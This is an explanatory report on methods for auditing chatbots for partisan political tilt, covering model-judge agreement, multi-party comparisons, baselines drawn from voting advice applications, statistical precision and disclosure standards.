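Model judges are most convincing when the task is simple. IssueBench had two of its authors independently classify 500 replies, and they disagreed on only 14. The best model judge, Llama 3.1 70B, scored 0.77 against their labels on the F1 measure, which combines missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. Most of its mistakes confused replies that "only" took one side with replies that "mostly" did, and merging those classes raised the score to 0.88. It almost never mistook a reply in favour for one against, the mistake that matters most when measuring the direction of a tilt.

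Judging whether two answers are equally good leaves more room for disagreement. On even-handedness, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with Claude Opus 4.1 on 94% of pairs and with GPT-5 on 92%. Much of this agreement could be due to chance, because most pairs were even-handed. Two judges who each gave that verdict at random 90% of the time would agree on 82% of pairs (0.9² + 0.1²). Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement, much as Krippendorff's alpha does. Using that 82%, kappa for Sonnet and GPT-5 would be (0.92 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.56. Anthropic reports 0.55 for them, which it calls moderate, and 0.76 for the two Claude models.

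Human graders in a similar test agreed with each other 85% of the time. The models agreed more often, but they may have learned the same habits from similar training text. Some of the human disagreement may be informative, since people with different politics can disagree about which argument is better. Anthropic doesn't report how often its model judges agreed with people, which would be a better test of whether their verdicts are right.

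The choice of judge affected Llama 4's result most. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair as even-handed when one answer avoided the request by saying the issue was complex, while Claude marked such pairs as uneven. Similarly, in the GPT-5.5 test, Claude Fable 5 sometimes counted an answer as covering both sides if it mentioned right-leaning ideas but gave them little credence, while GPT-5.6 Sol did not. When GPT-5.6 Sol scored the newspaper's own set of answers, it matched 178 of the 180 original labels, so a precise definition of "both sides" can produce high agreement.

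Agreement alone can't rule out a political tilt that the judges share. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, had models classify news articles and found that they often labelled neutral ones as left-leaning. The models correctly identified 19.2% of far-left content but only 2.0% of far-right content. A judge that made the same errors would score neutral answers as left-leaning and miss strongly right-wing ones. Classifying news is a different task from comparing two chatbot answers, so the size of the error may differ.

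Developers face a related problem when a model scores its own answers. If GPT-5 uses a loaded term in an answer, it may also fail to flag that term when judging the answer. Anthropic's use of a competitor's model as a second judge helps only with errors that the two models don't share.

An auditor can test a judge by changing only the party names in a text and checking whether the score changes. The auditor should also swap the order of the two answers, in case the judge prefers whichever comes first. Supporters of each party should score a sample of the same texts, and the auditor should list each group's results separately, because an average could hide that the judge agrees much more with one party's supporters than with the other's.

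### From two parties to fifteen

Most of these tests divide politics into two sides. OpenAI's questions range from liberal to conservative, Anthropic's pairs have two opposing positions, and IssueBench's partisan comparison uses Democrats and Republicans. In countries with many parties, a chatbot can treat left and right equally and still favour one party over others with similar positions.

Miyazaki and Hall found such a case in Japan. They gave five models, including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, invented voter profiles and collected 36,300 recommendations. When a profile contained left-leaning positions, all five models converged on the Japanese Communist Party, although other parties held the same positions on those issues. A follow-up with four of the most powerful models available in March 2026 found the same pattern. A left-right score would miss this, as it would miss the Dutch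 chatbots' errors within a bloc.

If an audit compares every party with every other, the number of pairs grows quickly. There are n × (n − 1) ÷ 2 pairs among n parties, which gives 21 for seven parties and 105 for fifteen. With 1,350 mirrored requests for each pair of parties, an audit of fifteen parties would need 141,750 pairs of answers. An audit needs far fewer answers if it sends each request once per party, for example for a leaflet supporting that party's housing policy, and compares each party's average score with the average for all parties. Fifteen parties and 1,350 requests then need 20,250 answers.

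Requests for and against a policy are still useful, but they can't distinguish between parties that agree on it. If four parties want a rent cap and three oppose it, a balanced answer on the cap may mention only the largest party on each side. The auditor therefore has to record the answer's overall stance, which parties it names, and how it describes each one.

Equal space is also harder to define. A 300-word answer that covers fifteen parties equally has 20 words for each, too few to explain a housing policy. The auditor could expect equal space for parties that hold seats, for all parties on the ballot, or for those with a position on the issue. Each choice gives new parties a different share, so auditors should state which one they are using before looking at the results.

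Studies of perceived slant would need larger or more targeted samples to cover small parties. Among 1,000 randomly chosen voters, a party with 2% of the vote has only about 20 supporters, too few for a reliable estimate of how they see the chatbot. Readers would also have to say which party an answer favours, not just whether it leans left or right. Model judges have a similar weakness if they have less information about small and new parties, as the chatbots in the German tests did about the BSW. A judge that lacks a party's position can't detect when an answer leaves it out, so the auditor should supply every party's positions along with the text.

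## Which audit methods carry over to open questions

Auditors can check a chatbot's account of party positions much as they check a voting advice application's, because the parties' published answers still serve as the reference. Testing the matching rule is much harder, since a chatbot has no written rule that auditors can replace with another. The other three methods are between these two in difficulty.

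| VAA audit method | Chatbot counterpart | Carries over unchanged | Needs adapting | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling statements | Resampling questions | Measuring how much the result depends on the selection | The source of the questions | Drawing from a complete list |
| Changing the matching rule | Changing one opinion in the prompt | Keeping everything else the same | Inferring the weights from the answers | Reading the rule or recalculating old advice |
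| Feeding in voter profiles | Describing a voter in a message | Using profiles with a known best party | Short, incomplete descriptions and repeated runs | Finding one right party for a vague description |
| Checking party positions | Asking where a party stands | Comparing the reply with the party's own answer | Coding free text, including "no position found" | Checking issues on which no party has published an answer |
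| Checking which parties appear | Asking questions that name no party | Comparing the result with the ballot | Estimating how often each party appears | Establishing from one answer that a party is excluded |

### Sampling questions and inferring the rule

Walgrave and colleagues could test 500,000 selections of statements because they had everyone's answers to all 50 on file. An auditor can similarly put 1,000 questions to a chatbot, score the replies, and then draw 200 of them at random thousands of times to see how much the result varies, without sending another prompt. The difficulty is choosing the 1,000 questions without a complete list to draw from.

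Parliamentary votes can supply another kind of complete list. Chen and colleagues included every motion put to a vote in a given period, so no expert had to select them. This gave them thousands of items, while a typical voting advice tool has 20 to 65. But politicians decide which motions to propose, and voters rarely phrase their questions like motions. A better check is to use two lists from different sources, such as chat logs and a survey of voters' concerns. If the tilt is similar on both, the choice of list probably didn't cause it. Resampling a single list can't show this, just as it couldn't reveal a slant in the Belgian shortlist.

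The matching rule is harder to audit. Researchers tested the rules of voting advice applications by running stored answers through several formulas, but Atkinson and Saproza point out that nobody can explain with certainty why a language model recommended a party to a particular person. An auditor can still estimate how a chatbot weighs issues by changing one opinion at a time. For example, a chatbot might recommend an anti-immigration party for 20% of a set of profiles. If moving every profile two points towards stricter immigration policy raises that share to 50%, and moving every profile two points towards lower taxes instead raises it to 25%, immigration has six times the effect of taxes on this party's share. If a published rule produces similar increases for both issues on the same profiles, the chatbot gives immigration more weight relative to taxes than the rule does.

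This estimate applies only to the profiles and the model version that the auditor used. Asking the chatbot to explain its recommendation can't replace the estimate, because the explanation is also generated text and may not match how the model chose the party.

### Profiles, positions and missing parties

*A normative set of criteria to increase political competence* describes several measures that suit profiles built from party positions, like the Dutch regulator's. One is the confusion matrix, a table with a row for each expected party and a column for each recommended party, which shows which parties lose recommendations and which gain them. Recall is the share of a party's own profiles that the tool matches to it. Precision is the share of the tool's recommendations for a party that went to that party's own profiles.

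An auditor needs both recall and precision. Suppose five parties have 100 profiles each, and a chatbot recommends Party A 250 times, 95 of them for Party A's own profiles. Recall is 95%, but precision is only 38%, because the other 155 recommendations should have gone to other parties.

Real users rarely list 30 opinions, so the auditor can shorten each profile in steps, for example to ten opinions and then to three, and apply the published matching rule each time. When several parties tie for first place, no single recommendation is correct, and the auditor can only test whether the chatbot favours some of the tied parties over others.

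Follow-up questions also complicate an audit, although some VAAs ask them too. *The Nordic Theory of Voting Advice Applications* (Tikkala, 2024) describes a tool from the Norwegian broadcaster NRK that, when two parties tie, shows an extra statement on which they differ. NRK has published the source code, so an auditor can reproduce every route through the questionnaire. A chatbot may take a different route each time, even with the same user, so the auditor has to run many conversations to estimate how often each party ranks first.

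Checking party positions requires less adaptation, but the reference answers have their own weaknesses. VAA makers whom Tikkala interviewed saw signs that parliamentary parties survey people on the statements and choose answers that will please their supporters. That is another reason to check the manifesto before counting a chatbot's deviation from a VAA answer as an error. Parties have also given no standard answers to many other questions voters ask, so a chatbot's accuracy on VAA statements may not carry over to those questions.

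To find out which parties a VAA leaves out, an auditor compares its list with the ballot. NRK and the Swedish broadcaster SVT, for instance, included only parties with seats in parliament. A chatbot might mention a party in one answer and omit it from the next, so the auditor has to estimate a rate. If a party appears in none of n independent answers, the upper limit for its true rate, with 95% confidence, is about

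3 ÷ n

If a party is missing from 30 answers, it could still appear in up to about 10% of answers overall. If it is missing from 300, the limit falls to about 1%. A low rate is evidence of tilt only if the party belonged in the answers, and a party with no housing policy doesn't belong in an answer about rents.

### Four baselines for the same result

Suppose a chatbot in a country with five parties recommends Party A to 24% of a representative sample of voters. The next table uses invented figures to show how the conclusion about partisan tilt depends on the baseline.

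| Baseline | Party A's share under the baseline | Tilt of the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares for five parties | 20% | +4 points |
| Party A's share of the vote | 30% | −6 points |
| A published matching rule | 18% | +6 points |
| Range across three established VAAs | 17% to 27% | none |

Equal shares suit a test with the same number of profiles for each party, but not a representative sample like this one. Vote shares are easy to look up, but they reflect more than policy, and a chatbot could match them by steering people towards well-known parties.

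A matching rule is more useful because anyone can apply it to the same voters and check the result, but it isn't the only reasonable rule. Stockinger, Maas and colleagues (2024) note in *Trustworthiness of voting advice applications in Europe* that there is no established correct answer to how someone should vote. An auditor should therefore apply several published rules and report whether the tilt has the same direction under all of them.

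Comparing a chatbot with the range of results from established VAAs allows for differences in statements and party positions as well as in rules, but that range can be very wide. In 2006, Kieskompas put the Dutch Socialist Party first for 12% of a group of users, while StemWijzer put it first for 28%. A chatbot could have put the party first for more than twice as many of these users as Kieskompas did and still stayed within the range. Adding another VAA may widen the range but cannot narrow it.

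The auditor can make the test stricter by selecting only voters to whom all the established VAAs recommend the same party. If the chatbot often names a different party for these voters, the cause is unlikely to be a quirk of one VAA. However, the sample is smaller, and it is easier because these voters are probably closer to a single party than the rest are.

*A perfect match?* uses a left-right scale as its baseline. The scale does not depend on VAAs, but it could miss errors within a bloc, such as those the Dutch regulator found.

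None of these baselines helps when a voter asks what a rent cap would do, because a good answer doesn't have to recommend anyone. For such questions, the auditor has to define equal treatment directly, for example as equally good help with mirrored requests.

### Whether any tool can be neutral

In *Electoral Dioramas*, the political philosophers Fossen and van den Brink (2015) object to the idea that a VAA is a mirror in which voters see their true place in politics. They compare it to a diorama, a miniature scene that somebody has arranged. Their argument seems to suggest that if every baseline involves a choice, tilt is only a matter of opinion.

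Their argument starts with the selection of statements, which research has found to have considerable and systematic effects on the advice. A completely neutral selection therefore seems impossible. Even a selection that favoured no party would have to represent what the election is about, which is politically disputed. Before the 2006 Dutch election, an anarchist collective made this point with a rival VAA called "stemijzer" (voting crowbar), which asked about issues the mainstream tools had left out, such as NATO membership and free public transport.

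Fossen and van den Brink also question the focus on policy. A VAA treats an election as a way of turning existing preferences into policy, but some theorists of democracy think debate should change people's preferences first. A voter may also have good reasons to choose a party for its leadership or its record. Improving a VAA's statements or formula can't settle these disagreements.

*When using Voter Advice Applications, citizens should be aware*, a short version of the argument, asks developers to make their choices explicit. It doesn't conclude that VAAs are worthless. In *Voting Advice Applications and Political Theory*, Anderson and Fossen likewise distinguish neutrality from non-partisanship between parties. They accept that developers can avoid favouring a party, and call this "no minor accomplishment", but argue that such developers still take sides on what democracy is for.

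An auditor can measure tilt without settling what democracy is for, because tilt concerns favouritism between parties. Whether Gemini gave the AfD ten points more than a certain distance rule did, for the same voters and issues, does not depend on one's view of issue voting. *A normative set of criteria to increase political competence* similarly accepts the comparison with a diorama but still tests whether a VAA recommends some parties too often.

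The auditor's standard may itself favour a party. Publishing it doesn't remove that problem, but it lets critics repeat the calculation with a different one. The auditor should choose the standard before seeing the results, because otherwise they could easily pick whichever one gave the verdict they preferred.

Atkinson and Saproza see an advantage in chatbots that let users say which issues matter to them instead of giving them a questionnaire. Users get more control over the subject, but the chatbot still selects the facts, arguments and parties in its answer. Because that selection can differ for the next user, critics have no fixed list of statements to examine.

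### A worked audit

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot's answers to open questions favour Party A. Each answer gets a tilt score from −1 to +1, where a positive score means the answer favours Party A and zero is the baseline. All the numbers in this example are invented.

The scores vary for three reasons. Different questions produce different scores, with a standard deviation of 0.30. Paraphrases of the same question differ by 0.15, and repeated runs of the same wording by 0.10. If Q is the number of questions, P the number of paraphrases of each and R the number of runs of each paraphrase, then

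standard error = √(0.30² ÷ Q + 0.15² ÷ (Q × P) + 0.10² ÷ (Q × P × R))

The standard error is roughly how far the audit's average score would typically be from the average over all the questions it could have asked. For 200 questions with five paraphrases and five runs of each, the formula gives

√(0.00045 + 0.0000225 + 0.000002) ≈ 0.022

For 38 questions with one wording and 100 runs, it gives

√(0.00237 + 0.00059 + 0.000003) ≈ 0.054

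The next table adds three other designs.

| Questions | Paraphrases of each | Runs of each paraphrase | Total answers | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5 | 5 | 5,000 | 0.022 |
| 38 | 1 | 100 | 3,800 | 0.054 |
| 38 | 1 | 1 | 38 | 0.057 |
| 200 | 1 | 1 | 200 | 0.025 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 1 | 5,000 | 0.010 |

Running the 38-question audit 100 times instead of once barely makes it more precise. Asking 200 questions once each gives a much more precise result than those 100 runs, with about a twentieth of the answers. Repeated runs reduce only the last term of the formula, so they can't substitute for adding questions.

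This difference can change the audit's conclusion. If the average score is 0.06, the 95% interval in the first design is about 0.02 to 0.10, which is evidence of a tilt towards Party A. In the second design, the interval is −0.05 to 0.17, so the chatbot could be tilted either way or not at all.

An auditor could easily miss this by treating all 3,800 answers as if only the runs varied, which would give a standard error of 0.10 ÷ √3,800, or about 0.002. That figure is correct for these 38 questions as worded, but more than 30 times too small for a claim about voters' questions in general.

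Miller (2024) derives the same division between questions and runs for tests of language models in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. The formula here adds a term for paraphrases because wording also affects the results of political tests. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found a robust gap between Spanish and English answers on economic questions in four of five models with a reworded questionnaire, but in only one with the official wording. Debevc and colleagues call a single pass through the Political Compass unreliable, partly because the test's economic score rests on only 18 questions.

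Real audits have to estimate the three standard deviations in a pilot. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) did this in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* for 16 models on 99 programming problems. Unlimited repetition would have narrowed the confidence intervals by at most 23%, and two or three runs were enough to estimate how much results varied between runs. In the invented audit, unlimited repetition would narrow the intervals by only about 4%. Programming tests have a clear pass mark, so the figure for political answers could be higher or lower.

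The limit can also differ between models. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) examines which brands chatbots recommend, a task closer to voting advice. A single run of each of 250 questions on three models gave a reliability of 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1, and five runs gave 0.95. But for five prompts put to Gemini alone, five runs gave only 0.27, and the data couldn't show how many runs would be enough.

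Miller advises against reducing the variation between runs by lowering the model's "temperature", a setting that controls how random its choices are, because this changes the behaviour under test. For example, a model that names Party A in 60% of runs at the setting users get might name it every time if it always gave its most likely answer.

Even 200 questions may contain less information than the formula assumes. If they cover 40 issues with five questions each, and scores within an issue have a correlation of 0.3, the first term grows by a factor of 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2 and the standard error rises from 0.022 to 0.032. Miller found that accounting for groups of related questions tripled the standard error on a reading test with several questions per passage. Adding new issues therefore reduces the standard error more than adding questions on the same issues.

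Model judges add an error that more questions don't reduce. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) finds that when judges differ in which systems they favour, only adding judges reduces this error. The same reasoning applies to judges that favour different parties. If judges' leanings towards Party A vary with a standard deviation of 0.04, using one judge raises the standard error in the first design from 0.022 to 0.046, and even unlimited questions would only lower it to 0.04. Using four judges lowers it to 0.030 with the original number of questions, provided the judges don't share the same leaning.

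The auditor also needs a stricter threshold when testing many parties. With 15 parties and the usual 5% threshold, a chatbot without any tilt would produce 0.75 false alarms on average. If the auditor divides the threshold by 15, a party's score has to be at least about 0.064 from zero even if the judges make no errors, so Party A's score of 0.06 would no longer be enough.

### Disclosure and repeat tests after updates

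VAA makers have had shared standards for disclosure since some 30 political scientists met in Lausanne in May 2013. *A normative set of criteria to increase political competence* reports that the resulting Lausanne Declaration asks makers to publish their matching algorithms and ensure that the design doesn't systematically favour a party. Ideally, they should also make clear that the tool measures closeness by agreement on policy issues.

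VAAs differ in how much they publish about their methods. StemWijzer and Wahl-O-Mat publish their statements, party answers and scoring rules. NRK and the Finnish newspaper Helsingin Sanomat have gone further by publishing source code. But Stockinger and colleagues used public information to check several European VAAs against the EU's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI, and found low scores on most of the seven requirements. Their checklist covers, among other things, whether a tool's developers name the parties it leaves out, acknowledge that its design involves subjective choices, and define and measure fairness.

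Chatbot companies could answer those questions too. They could also publish the model version, the instructions for political topics, the search settings and the results of their own tests for each party. That would help auditors design and repeat tests, but voters still couldn't recalculate the advice, as they can when a VAA publishes its rule. *A normative set of criteria to increase political competence* similarly distinguishes openness from accountability, arguing that a VAA based on a neural network can fall short on accountability because nobody can clearly relate its recommendation to the policy issues.

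In *Quality Standards of Voting Advice Applications*, Marschall, Fivaz and colleagues describe the Lausanne Declaration as the only attempt so far to set quality standards for VAAs. They consider it largely outdated, partly because of language models and chatbots. A new version could require auditors to publish their prompts, the chatbot's full answers, the baseline and the judges' instructions. If auditors published every question in advance, a company could tune its chatbot to them, so auditors could release half before the election and the rest afterwards.

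Any published result can also go out of date quickly. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) lists silent model updates among the reasons why the same prompt can give different results later. Cen and colleagues saw several models' answers change on the same day in 2024 without an announced update. VAAs can also change during a campaign. Tikkala recounts that before the 2019 Finnish election, a small party had its candidates give identical answers because Helsingin Sanomat's algorithm rewarded uniformity, and the newspaper altered the algorithm after launch. But an auditor who has a VAA's old and new rules can run the same answers through both and see exactly what changed.

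For a chatbot, the auditor can put a small fixed set of questions to it every day and repeat the full audit when the scores shift. Here repeated runs are useful. If the wording stays the same and the model doesn't change, the differences between questions and paraphrases cancel out when the auditor compares two days. With 50 questions and one run of each, the standard error of the daily change is

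√(2 × 0.10² ÷ 50) = 0.02

Running each question four times halves it to 0.01. At the usual 5% threshold, 100 daily comparisons would produce about five false alarms even if nothing changed, so the auditor should confirm a shift the next day before repeating the full audit. The daily set can also miss an update that affects only other topics. A full audit shortly before voting begins would reduce that risk. The auditor should save every answer with its date, because the company may have withdrawn the version tested by the time someone disputes the result.
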